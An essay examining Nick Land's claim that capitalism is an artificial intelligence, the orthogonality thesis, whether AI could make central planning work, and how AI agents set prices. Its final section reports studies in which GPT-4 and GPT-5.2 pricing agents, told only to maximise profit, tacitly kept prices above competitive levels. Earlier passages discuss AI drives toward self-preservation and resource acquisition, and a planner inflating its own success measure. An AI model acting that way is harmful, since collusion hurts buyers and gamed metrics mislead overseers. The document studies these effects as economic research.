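Land's idea that capital grows for the sake of growing goes back to Karl Marx. A farmer who sells wheat for 100 and buys a coat has what she wanted and can stop. A merchant who buys cotton for 100 and sells it for 110 starts and ends with money, so the extra 10 was the only point of the exchange. He can invest the 110 in the same way, and never reaches a natural stopping point. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) quotes a passage in which Marx called the circulation of money as capital "an end in itself" and said it had no limits.

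The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk explained why this growth involves technology. A man who lives some way from a spring can walk there whenever he is thirsty and drink from his hands. If he first makes a bucket, he can carry home enough for the day, and if he lays a pipe, he has running water. Each method is more roundabout than the last because he puts off drinking to build something that will yield more water later. In Urbanomic's *Teleoplexy*, Land concludes that saving and technology are parts of one process, and that under capitalism economics and technology are barely distinct.

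Land took the idea of a process that keeps breaking its own limits from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, positive feedback makes the sound louder until it howls. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as positive feedback between commerce and industry, each of which speeds up the other. He calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master". In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari had suggested that revolutionaries might do better to push the market further instead of withdrawing from it. The critic Benjamin Noys later named this way of thinking accelerationism.

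Tuomas objects that Land reads Deleuze and Guattari selectively. They also described how capitalism restores limits, and they warned in 1980 that breaking limits could do harm. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê reminds Land of Deleuze and Guattari's remark that states, nations and families all return. Land answers that he does not treat the two as authorities. He can borrow part of a theory, but he still has to explain why states and families have survived centuries of capitalism.

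### The argument in four premises

Land does not set out his case step by step. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Owners of capital reinvest their profits in better means of production.
2. Profit and loss correct their mistakes.
3. A process that corrects and improves itself is intelligent.
4. Machine intelligence is where this process leads.

Lê argues that competition forces owners to reinvest. A chair maker who spends her profits on a villa will lose customers to rivals who spend theirs on better saws. But profit and growth are only weakly linked among Italian and French firms, which suggests that the pressure to reinvest is often weaker than this. Land himself complains that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on other things.

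Land could avoid such counterexamples by defining capital to exclude them. In his introduction to accelerationism, he writes that anything able to keep feeding acceleration must be capital. The money spent on the villa would then not count as capital, so it wouldn't contradict his premise. But the premise would then be true of any economy, even one where owners spend nearly everything on villas. Economists have the same problem if they define a firm's fitness as whatever makes it grow.

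Profit and loss correct some mistakes, since a firm that makes chairs nobody wants loses money. They don't correct mistakes that don't appear in the owner's accounts, such as the dye works' damage to the fishery. Land would not mind that people suffer from this, because he doesn't think the process exists for their benefit. But a fishery is also a means of production, so a process that destroys it without recording a loss is poor at protecting its own growth. Tuomas raises the climate crisis as a similar objection to Land's vision of where acceleration leads.

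Whether self-correction and self-improvement amount to intelligence depends on what "intelligence" means. On his blog, Land defined it as the ability to create order in one place, against the general tendency towards disorder, by correcting behaviour according to its results. Natural selection meets this definition, and a refrigerator with a thermostat comes close. Most people also expect an intelligent system to handle unfamiliar problems.

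Land's own example of Bitcoin shows the difference. His *Crypto-Current, An Introduction to Bitcoin and Philosophy* describes the currency as a self-reinforcing cycle. "Miners" compete to earn new coins, and their computing also protects the record of payments. When the price of a coin rises, more miners join and buy faster chips. The system rejects false payments and its equipment improves, but the chips only get better at one repetitive calculation.

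Capitalism as a whole solves unfamiliar problems, but people do most of the thinking. Land could reply that brains think even though single brain cells don't. The comparison is imperfect, because brain cells understand nothing, while capitalism seems to need people who understand a lot. Gode and Sunder's random traders could run a market efficiently, but they would never have invented any products to sell.

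The premise that capitalism leads to machine intelligence looks much stronger now than it did in 1993, since companies competing for profit build the most capable AI models. But they had help from governments, including the US Navy, for example, which paid for Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron.

Land also suggests that the future machine helps bring itself about. Tyler's 2026 essay *The Future Takes Care of Itself* explains that, for Land, an unfinished "Capital-AI" already affects the present by selecting the paths along which it will emerge. An ordinary way to understand this is that investors who expect AI to be valuable pay for it today. But they are acting on a present expectation, which could be wrong. In the 1840s, for example, British investors bought shares in railway lines that no company ever built.

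### From "leads to" to "is"

Capitalism could produce AI without being AI, just as a foundry produces bells without being a bell. Land's claim requires capitalism to become AI the way a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, remaining the same organism throughout. *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* reads him this way. On that reading, capitalism is the process by which artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) comes into being.

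Capitalism might turn out to be like the caterpillar if AI agents took over investment and put the profits into better AI agents, with no need for human workers, customers or owners. But AI could also develop without taking over investment. A government could build it in an economy with no private capital, and a hospital could use it without investing for profit.

In *Capitalism as Singularity*, Lê equates capitalism with AI and accepts a surprising consequence, that the technological singularity has already happened. (The singularity is usually a future point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence.) This makes the claim that capitalism is AI less informative, because if an economy of steam engines and ledgers already counts as AI, the term no longer distinguishes the machines that companies have recently built from the markets that funded them.

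Land's views on politics also count against the claim that capitalism is an artificial intelligence. He tells Lê that people hold ordinary property only with the permission of a political authority, and that libertarians are naive to ignore this. In his account, capitalism began in northern Italy because the city states were too divided to contain it, and engineers could sell each one an advantage over the others. China's rulers, he says, were "stupendously good" at stopping it. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes an early book in which Land wrote that capitalism has never existed "as an achieved system", because politics has always restrained it. These observations are reasonable, and a process that depends on permission is not yet an autonomous intelligence. At most, they leave open that capitalism could become one.

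### A formal model of capital

Carissimo and Korecki, two researchers at ETH Zurich, tried to make the idea precise using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Their model divides capital into its smallest units, such as single cents. Each unit gives whoever controls it some ability to observe and to act. Someone with 5 euros can look at a café's menu and order a coffee, while someone with 5 million can commission a market survey and open a chain of cafés. Some actions generate new units of capital.

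People, companies and countries are agents that control groups of units. The more units an agent has, the more it can do. Its goal is to make

Σ γ^*t* *r*ₜ

as large as possible, where *r*ₜ is the number of units it gains at time *t*, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much future gains count. Suppose a company can gain 10 now or 12 in two years. If γ is 0.9, the later gain counts as 12 × 0.81 = 9.7, so the company should take the 10. If γ is 0.95, it counts as 10.8, so the company should wait.

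Agents may choose their actions by calculation or in what Carissimo and Korecki call qualitative ways, such as following an ethical code. Carissimo and Korecki class all calculation as optimisation, and they use "AI" to mean models that developers train by optimisation. They conclude that the more optimisation drives capital, the more artificially intelligent it is. By this standard, a market of trading algorithms is more artificially intelligent than a village of farmers who follow custom. They also argue that existing AI systems are agents of capital. A recommender system, for example, turns valuable data about users into attention that a company can sell to advertisers.

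The model is much clearer than Land's essays, and it makes the question one of degree. But it offers no way to measure the proportion, and one of its starting assumptions is that agents pursue accumulation. It also treats calculation as a sign of intelligence, although a fund calculates just as much with a bad formula as with a good one.

Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that maximising capital is ill-defined in an open system. A chess program chooses among moves that the rules fix in advance, but in an economy inventions create new possibilities and some actions permanently destroy old ones, as when loggers cut down the last tree of a species. Agents can still try to accumulate more, but they may never reach a maximum. The researchers also say that nobody can attribute intent to what optimisation produces, so their version of capital lacks the purpose that Land gives it.

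### Whether capital has one goal

In Carissimo and Korecki's model, each agent tries to increase its own capital, but this doesn't necessarily maximize the total. Suppose two ferry companies serve an island with one boat each, and each makes a profit of 50. If one adds a boat, it makes 60 and the other makes 20. If both add one, each makes 30. Each company earns more by adding a boat whatever the other does, so both do, and total profit falls from 100 to 60. A single owner of both companies, trying to accumulate as much capital as possible, would have kept two boats. The combined demand of many sensible buyers also need not resemble the demand of a single buyer.

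Land would not deny the rivalry. He tells Lê that capitalism began by exploiting people's failure to coordinate, and has worked that way ever since. Rivals can sometimes serve a common goal, as the competing programs in Baum and Durdanovic's Hayek machine did when they solved puzzles together. But its designers chose the goal and set rules that tied each program's profit to it. Nobody has set such rules for the ferries. The companies could gain a single goal by merging, but that would end the competition between them, which Land thinks drives the process.

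Carissimo and Korecki propose measuring the entropy of capital, or how unpredictable it is, which could track how united capital is. Suppose two units of capital can each go into ships or mines. If each unit has a different owner and each owner tosses a coin to decide, there are four equally likely results, or 2 bits of entropy. If one owner tosses a single coin and moves both units together, there are two equally likely results, or 1 bit. Lower entropy can therefore be a sign of more coordinated control, but not of intelligence, because investors who panic and all sell at once are also easy to predict.

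Capital might still move in a consistent direction without having a goal. If firms that reinvest grow faster than the rest, they will own a growing share of the economy, even if nobody intends this.

### Whether an intelligence can have any goal

Land's thesis also conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is a highly intelligent AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. If such an AI is possible, machine intelligence need not share capital's goal of growth.

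In blog essays from the 2010s, Land argued against orthogonality. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities. Most AI safety researchers see these as means to the AI's final goal. Land thinks they are the only real ends, and that nature has only ever produced final purposes by exaggerating means. Land could say the same of Marx's merchant, who once wanted money for what it could buy and now wants it for its own sake.

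Land also argues that an AI devoted to increasing its own intelligence would outcompete any AI held back by other goals. Some of his defenders add that keeping a fixed goal takes work. As the paperclip maker's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, while a rival that values intelligence for its own sake avoids this work.

Neither argument rules out the paperclip maker. It could spend all its effort on becoming more intelligent while it had rivals, and make paperclips afterwards. Until then, it would be at little or no competitive disadvantage. Remembering what a paperclip is might take only a tiny share of such a system's resources, though nobody has measured this. If one AI got far enough ahead to end the competition, selection would no longer act on its goals.

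Land's best-known argument changes an older thought experiment. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die, which illustrates why an intelligent being would protect its present goals. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who had taken the pill could understand the changes. Land argues that people have no better guide to what is right than intelligence. He adds that anyone who considers whether to think has already begun to think, and that people who refuse will lose to those who don't.

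But Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change his values, or first try to work out what keeping his values would mean. He can also value thinking and still refuse the pill, as a careful person might refuse brain surgery with unknown effects. And if those who take the pill do win, that shows they are powerful but doesn't show that their new values are better.

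### Taylor's middle position

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared intelligence and goals to two axes at right angles, meaning that they can vary independently. Land prefers a diagonal, on which they move together. In 2024, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that the relation is oblique, somewhere between the two. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change values but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones.

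She partly defends Land's pill. Gandhi may plan to study ethics before he decides, but in practice studying ethics also changes people's values. This is often true, though some people study ethics and conclude that they should keep their values.

Taylor argues that people express their values in terms of what they think exists. Suppose a woman wants to remain the same person, and believes that this means keeping the same atoms. If she learns that carbon atoms of the same kind are physically indistinguishable, she has to decide what she wants now, and she can't work that out from her old value.

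Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose a man will pay up to 100 to avoid a flood. He may think it has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost him 1,000, or a 20 percent chance and would cost him 500. His behaviour is the same either way. Since intelligence changes beliefs, Taylor infers that it probably changes values too. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because two states of mind can differ even if they lead to the same choice. Taylor considers it weaker than some of her other arguments.

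Taylor's main model is the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, which sets its probabilities through a market of trading programs. Its probabilities for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved shift as it learns, and different inductors may settle on different ones. She thinks the values of an advanced AI could behave in the same way, neither fixed from the start nor certain to converge.

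This is a good account of how people change their minds about what matters. It challenges the idea that developers can choose an AI's goal first and add intelligence later without affecting the goal. It does not show that the paperclip maker is impossible, and Taylor accepts that something close to it could exist in theory. She roughly guesses that the relation between intelligence and goals is only 3 degrees from Land's diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what the number would measure. She also doubts that a superintelligence could share people's present values. But if AIs can end up with different values, how developers build them still matters, and AI will not necessarily have the same goal as capital.

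### Politics as an AI safety project

If capitalism were an AI, governing it would be a form of AI alignment. Lê draws this conclusion and describes communism, fascism and social democracy as projects to make the AI friendly, by abolishing it or subordinating it to something else. Land agrees that AI safety and anti-capitalism are at least strongly analogous. Both try to stop a powerful process from pursuing a narrow target at people's expense. However, developers can copy an AI model, test it on thousands of tasks and retrain it, while no government can rerun its economy with a different tax. But an economy includes millions of people who can strike, vote or change the law.

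Several critics think Land's language makes these people hard to see. Tyler argues that Land treats a historical tendency as a basic principle of reality, so that labour, colonial violence, law and class conflict fade into the background. If capital is the only agent, a strike looks like friction in a machine, although the strikers may be deciding how a factory will run. Tyler also agrees with Noys that accelerationists risk making capitalism's destructive speed exciting. Still, he thinks Land captures the real experience of technical systems now changing faster than people can discuss them.

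In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff analyse AI using Marx's concepts of labour, surplus value and class. They treat AI as machinery that some people own and can use to reduce their need for other people's work. Their analysis can therefore address Land's worry about an economy that needs people less and less, without assuming that the economy has a mind or purposes of its own.

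## Whether AI can take over the market's work of coordination

In 2026 Martin Sandbu, a columnist for the *Financial Times*, reopened the debate that Mises had begun in 1920. He suggested that an AI with access to all the data that people's devices record about their transactions could predict who wants, needs or can make something, and at what cost, better than market prices can. The economist Craig Pirrong quotes Sandbu's column in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a 2026 post on his blog Streetwise Professor, and replies that even this much data would be only a sliver of what people use to make economic decisions.

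The two are partly arguing about different problems. Suppose a planner has to calculate how much wood, glue and labour it will take to supply a town with chairs. The planner must collect facts from other people, such as how many chairs a workshop can make in a week. But some useful knowledge doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows of a cheaper way to join the legs until someone has tried it, and a workshop might try it only because a rival is taking its customers. Even if AI were very good at collecting facts and calculating with them, the planner could still lack the cheaper joint.

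### Calculating a plan

Critics of planning often said that nobody could do the calculations it requires. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott repeats a Soviet economist's remark that the world's population would need millions of years to solve the equations for an economic plan for Ukraine. The argument is still in use. In *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* (2026), Boboc cites an estimate that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take a leading supercomputer 10.5 quintillion years.

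A figure that large seems to be based on the assumption that any equation can involve any of the unknowns, so that the computation grows with the cube of the number of equations. In practice most products need only a few inputs. A bakery, for example, uses flour and electricity but no turbines. A planner can use this to reduce the computation.

Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. The public wants 80 tonnes of coal and 30 of steel. Making those amounts uses up 15 tonnes of coal and 8 of steel, so the planner raises the targets to 95 and 38. The new targets use up 19 tonnes of coal and 9.5 of steel, which gives 99 and 39.5. After a few more rounds the plan settles at 100 tonnes of coal and 40 of steel. In symbols, the planner is solving

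*x* = *Ax* + *d*,

where *x* is the list of outputs, *A* holds the recipes and *d* is what the public wants.

Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found that an ordinary computer could easily solve such a plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones. He would recalculate it every night. Calculation has therefore not been the main obstacle to plans of this kind for some time, even without AI. The difficulty of finding equilibrium prices is not an obstacle either, because the planner doesn't need to find them. But the method takes the production recipes and the public's wants as given. *Max*, a thought experiment by the legal scholar Edward Parson, asks how an economy might work if it were run by an AI planner with unlimited computing power. Even that planner would need information about recipes and wants.

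### Collecting what people know

Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, argue that Hayek made information look harder to collect than it is by treating it as something inside people's heads. Trade has always relied on physical records, from the stones that marked mortgaged land in ancient Attica to a modern firm's ledgers, and computers can store and send such records. A planner can learn what people want from shops' reports of how fast each product is selling and from votes on things like the size of the health service.

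This is a good answer to some of Hayek's examples, since a shipping company can now list a half-empty steamer in seconds. Cockshott and Cottrell are less convincing when they assume that shops would price goods by the labour they contain, because hours of labour leave out the scarcity of raw materials, as Mises objected.

The best argument for collecting data directly is that prices miss some of what matters. In the earlier example of the medicine, 16,000 poor patients had no effect on the market because they couldn't pay the price. A planner with access to medical records could count them. Sandbu's AI would be most useful where need and ability to pay differ this much.

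People also have to report truthfully. Samothrakis would ask a dairy how much milk it needs for one, two and three pounds of cheese, and fit a curve to the answers. He assumes that everyone has an interest in cooperating, but a manager may overstate his need for milk if he expects to get an easier target by doing so. Pirrong points out that firms already struggle to learn what their own employees know, and use accounting systems and pay schemes to get it out of them. AI could catch some lies by comparing reports with sensor data or with reports from other dairies, but an honest report from an unusual dairy may look like a lie.

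### Who should own two cafés

AI may matter most where people could never have written down what they know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI turns this tacit knowledge into something a head office can store and copy. For example, an AI model can learn skills from recordings of workers who would find those skills hard to explain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model of ownership to study how this affects the control of businesses.

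Imagine two cafés, each with a manager, and a headquarters. All three parties can put in effort that no contract fully covers, such as getting to know what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the profits, and each party's share depends on what it would add to every group it could join. (Economists call this division the Shapley value.) The managers can't team up without headquarters. For an extra hour of effort, a manager then receives

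- a third of what the hour adds when all three work together,
- a sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters,
- half of what it adds when she works alone.

Ownership changes the last two amounts, because it determines which cafés she and headquarters can use if the others walk away. Two numbers describe the business. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more her effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés together than when it runs only hers. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value with headquarters that she could produce alone.

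Suppose an hour of her effort adds 60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved, and α is 0.2. If she owns the café, she gets a sixth of 60, which is 10, and half of 12, which is 6. That makes 16, on top of her third of what the hour adds when everyone works together. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can do nothing alone and loses the 6, but the 10 becomes 10λ. The two arrangements motivate her equally when λ is 1.6. In general, central ownership motivates her more if

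λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. Each party gets only part of the value its effort adds, so they all make too little effort, and stronger incentives make the business more valuable. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better when λ is above the threshold. It can also be better when λ is below the threshold, if headquarters' effort matters enough.

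Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, and she can't pass that knowledge on. If headquarters owns both cafés but is working with only one manager, it can run only that manager's café, so the coordination gain isn't counted in that part of the sum. Each manager gets 10 under central ownership and 16 if she owns her café, however large λ is. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so the managers should own the cafés. But if AI codifies what the managers know, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the ovens, and the threshold of 1.6 applies again.

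A headquarters may also have too many cafés to think about. If there are *N* similar cafés and it can keep track of *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 50 needs a coordination gain of about 2.4, while one that can handle all 100 needs only about 1.2. AI makes central ownership more attractive by raising *K*.

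The model applies to both firms and states, but it fits firms better. A café chain that makes every decision at head office still has to buy milk and can lose customers to another chain, so it can find out that head office was wrong. A state that owned every café would have no such check, and the model does not show that it could do without one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation may weaken people's reasons to develop their own skills. A manager who expects head office to copy whatever she learns about the neighbourhood may stop learning, which would leave less for AI to codify.

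### Bigger firms or smaller ones

The evidence Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review comes mostly from before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each one should stock. The share of sales held by the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent, and firms that invest more in information technology have tended to grow larger.

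The two chains show that software can take decisions away from local managers. The figures on market share are weaker evidence, since a company can grow by merging or by buying more cheaply while its shop managers keep their freedom. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say researchers still need to test whether firms centralise their decisions after adopting AI. But the two chains make it hard to accept the claim in *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that AI cannot make central planning viable even inside a firm.

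AI could also make business more decentralized. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb observes that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as how to market or manage suppliers, is at headquarters, while the local work is already written down in a manual. If AI codifies what headquarters knows, the owner of a franchised café may no longer need headquarters. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. Online marketplaces already give small sellers sophisticated tools for payments and deliveries while leaving business decisions to them.

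In the café model, Goldfarb's argument amounts to a rise in α. If AI lets a manager achieve 60 percent of her value alone instead of 20 percent, the coordination gain has to exceed 2.8 before central ownership is sure to be better. AI could easily raise both λ and α, and the model doesn't show which will rise more. Goldfarb thinks much depends on whether several AI developers keep competing, so that small businesses can get good models cheaply. He also questions drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms.

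### A simulated planner against a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in the same invented economies, each with 150 sectors. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3 percent, calculates outputs with the method from the coal and steel example, and gives priority to essential goods. In the first market, 140 firms adjust their output to expected profits over ten rounds, and prices rise where there is a shortage. The second, called the "meta-market," has smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate program adds up eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution, using many sets of weights.

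| Result (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, first ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Average loss, 100 extra economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner did better in every economy. The program also searched for conditions under which the planner would do worse and found none, though each of its five searches ran for only 18 steps.

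Fernández Salguero explains that much of this success was built into the simulation. It assigns firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm and no firm can move into them, while the planner supplies every sector. The market's firms don't have to buy inputs from one another, so the network of recipes that guides the planner doesn't affect their decisions. The simulation also assumes that the planner never violates people's rights, and it counts everything the planner makes as available to the public. In the coal and steel example, the planner would get credit for 100 tonnes of coal even though 20 of them went into making steel.

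He also concedes that the comparison is not yet "a common discovery problem". The planner receives the recipes, the capacities and a summary of local information. Nobody on either side can invent a product or a method, and innovation appears only as a penalty that grows when conditions are bad. Despite the paper's title, the simulation doesn't test polycentric planning, in which many partly independent centres make decisions, because its planner is a single algorithm. The experiment is useful evidence that computers can allocate known goods by known methods, and a later version could fix the flaws.

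Nobody has fairly tested computer-aided planning against markets in a real economy. The best-known attempt at such planning is Project Cybersyn, which the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile in the early 1970s. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), an article by opponents of planning, presents it as a system for coordinating the entire national economy from one operations room. Fernández Salguero describes a more modest plan in which factories would send in frequent reports, software would pick out unusual figures, and people would decide what to do, passing only some problems up to a higher level. Cybersyn was only partly working when the coup of 1973 ended it, so neither side can claim it as proof.

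### Data that only competition creates

Economists who oppose planning now rely mainly on this problem to make their case. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère (2026) argue that prices result from a process of discovery and cannot serve as its inputs. Lithium, for example, has a price because buyers and sellers compete over it, and an AI that replaced them would have no such price to use. Pirrong makes the same objection to Sandbu's proposal, arguing that if AI decides who gets what, the transactions it was supposed to learn from will never happen.

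The objection is strong against a plan that replaces all trade, but weaker against Cockshott and Cottrell's plan, which would let people choose what to buy in shops, as Lange's would have. Their planner would still see that nobody wants the three-legged chairs. Trade between firms would disappear, though. A planner can calculate lithium's value from a list of its known uses, but nobody would be making offers based on a use that isn't on the list.

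Electricity shows how far central calculation can go when others supply the data. In parts of the United States, a central operator collects offers from power companies and bids from buyers for each location and hour, sometimes for every five minutes. A program then works out which plants should run. Pirrong himself says that these systems resemble Lange's planning in crucial ways. But the companies own their plants and decide what to offer. A company that overestimates its costs may see a rival's plant run instead, so it has a reason to estimate them accurately and to look for cheaper ways to generate power.

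AI can replace some of this information with predictions. A model trained on millions of purchases might forecast sales of a new biscuit better than the bakery's owner could. Its forecasts will be worst where the past is a poor guide. People will need new data to find out when that has happened, so the planner would have to try things to get it.

### Experiments without rivals

An AI planner could run its own experiments, which would in some ways be better than the market's. It could give a new menu to 50 cafés picked at random and compare them with 50 others, whereas rival cafés differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure why one succeeds. It could share the result with everyone at once. It could also avoid the waste in the chair example, where 14 firms together spent everything they could expect to gain.

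A single planner would find it harder to try ideas it thinks are bad. Suppose a good but strange idea has a 20 percent chance of convincing any one funder. If ten funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Ten funders will also fund more bad ideas. If each accepts a hopeless idea 10 percent of the time, about 65 percent of hopeless ideas will get funded by at least one of them. Having many funders is worthwhile when a success brings in much more than a failure costs and the funders disagree with each other. Ten copies of the same AI model might all reject the same ideas, in which case an idea would have no better chance with ten copies than with one.

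Some socialists have proposed an innovation budget, a fixed share of society's labour that anyone with a new idea could apply for. Two or more agencies would divide it, so that an inventor whom one agency rejects could try another. In the example above, a second agency raises the good idea's chances from 20 to 36 percent, which is still far below its chances with ten funders.

In an essay for the IMF (2025), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey contrasts Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, the computing centre that the Soviet Union built on the edge of Moscow. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that were trying different things, while officials in Moscow directed all the work in Zelenograd. The Soviet Union had plenty of scientists, and Frey blames its failure on institutions that discouraged exploration. The two places also differed in wealth, politics and access to foreign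 technology, so the comparison can't show how much difference central control made. It also doesn't show that a planner has to be as rigid as the Soviet one.

### Who bears the losses

Boettke and Giguère emphasise that when an experiment fails in a market, the entrepreneur loses money. Her investors lose money too, and so may workers and suppliers who had no say. When a planner's experiment fails, the whole public pays, which has the one advantage of spreading the loss thinly. In a market, a baker who could lose her house if a new oven fails may never try it, even if it would be worth trying on average.

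But somebody has to decide when a failing venture should stop. A baker who runs out of money has to stop. A state enterprise can ask for more, and its managers may expect to get it, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint. An AI planner would have no money of its own to lose, but its designers could score it on results and replace it if it did badly. That might make it quicker than a proud official to abandon a failure. The designers would then need a measure of success that the planner couldn't inflate, for example by changing what it counts.

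In Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous argues that the problem with socialism is missing property rights, as Mises thought, and that Hayek was wrong to make it one of knowledge. He says nobody can calculate a real profit without an owner who stands to gain or lose. This is overstated, because a planner can estimate what resources would have produced elsewhere, but he is right that better data wouldn't give anyone a reason to act on the estimate. A planner could create that incentive by giving many AI agents their own budgets and closing down those that lost money, much as Baum and Durdanovic did in their Hayek machine. Doing so would bring back much of the market, with the state as the only owner.

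Concentrated ownership brings dangers that have little to do with calculation. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu writes that Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, but used it to take as much grain as possible. A planner with better data could use it to take more from people as well as to do more good.

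Acemoglu agrees with Hayek that planners can't reduce everything people know to statistics, and he considers AI socialism only a superficial challenge to Hayek's argument. He is more troubled that, within market economies, a few large companies build the leading AI models and much of humanity may come to get its information from a single model. Thinking Machines, an AI company, has made a similar point, citing Hayek to argue that gathering knowledge for one centralised intelligence has the same problems as central planning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek. Those problems may limit how well such a system works, but they won't necessarily stop a company from building one. Acemoglu concludes that keeping decisions dispersed may now require regulation, even though people have used Hayek's argument to oppose regulation for decades.

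## What happens to prices and competition when AI agents trade

Even if decisions stay dispersed among many firms, the firms may leave them to AI agents. Prices carry information partly because sellers undercut one another and traders act on what they know. If AI agents do less of either, prices will become less informative, however capable the agents are.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Economists often test pricing software in a market where two firms sell similar goods that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.47, meaning that if both firms charge it, neither can earn more that period by changing its own price. At that price, each firm earns about 22 per period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 per period from each.

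If both firms charge 1.92, one of them can cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41, as long as the other doesn't respond. But if the other responds and both end up at 1.47, the first firm gains 7 for one period and loses more than 11 in every period after that. A firm that expects a price war may therefore keep its price at 1.92.

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level although nobody told it to collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues produced such collusion in a simulated market with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each price will earn, now and later. The programs responded to a price cut with several periods of low prices, then gradually raised prices again. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so economists doubted that firms would use them.

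The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as how often prices changed. Stations that seemed to have adopted the software raised their margins by 9 percent on average, but those with no local competitors did not. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only estimated demand better should have raised margins at isolated stations too.

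### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano's market in runs of 300 periods. Each agent received recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not message each other and were not told that their competitor was a program. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

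One version of the instructions added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and prices under that version averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. Another version only repeated the importance of profit, and prices were even higher, in some runs above the monopoly price. When Fish and her co-authors repeated this second version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, the average price was 1.79.

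Some of the agents' notes warned against price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers reset old runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was about 0.04 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered the next price by about the same amount.

But the agents may have overestimated the danger. When a competitor cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the high-price instructions typically lowered its own by only 0.01 in the next period, and eventually by about 0.02 if the cut lasted. Cutting from 1.92 to 1.66 would have stayed profitable against such a weak response. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one that charged less earned more. A sudden large cut might have provoked a stronger response than these averages suggest.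 Still, some of the high prices may have lasted only because neither agent tried low ones for long, and a competitor more willing to cut could have brought them down.

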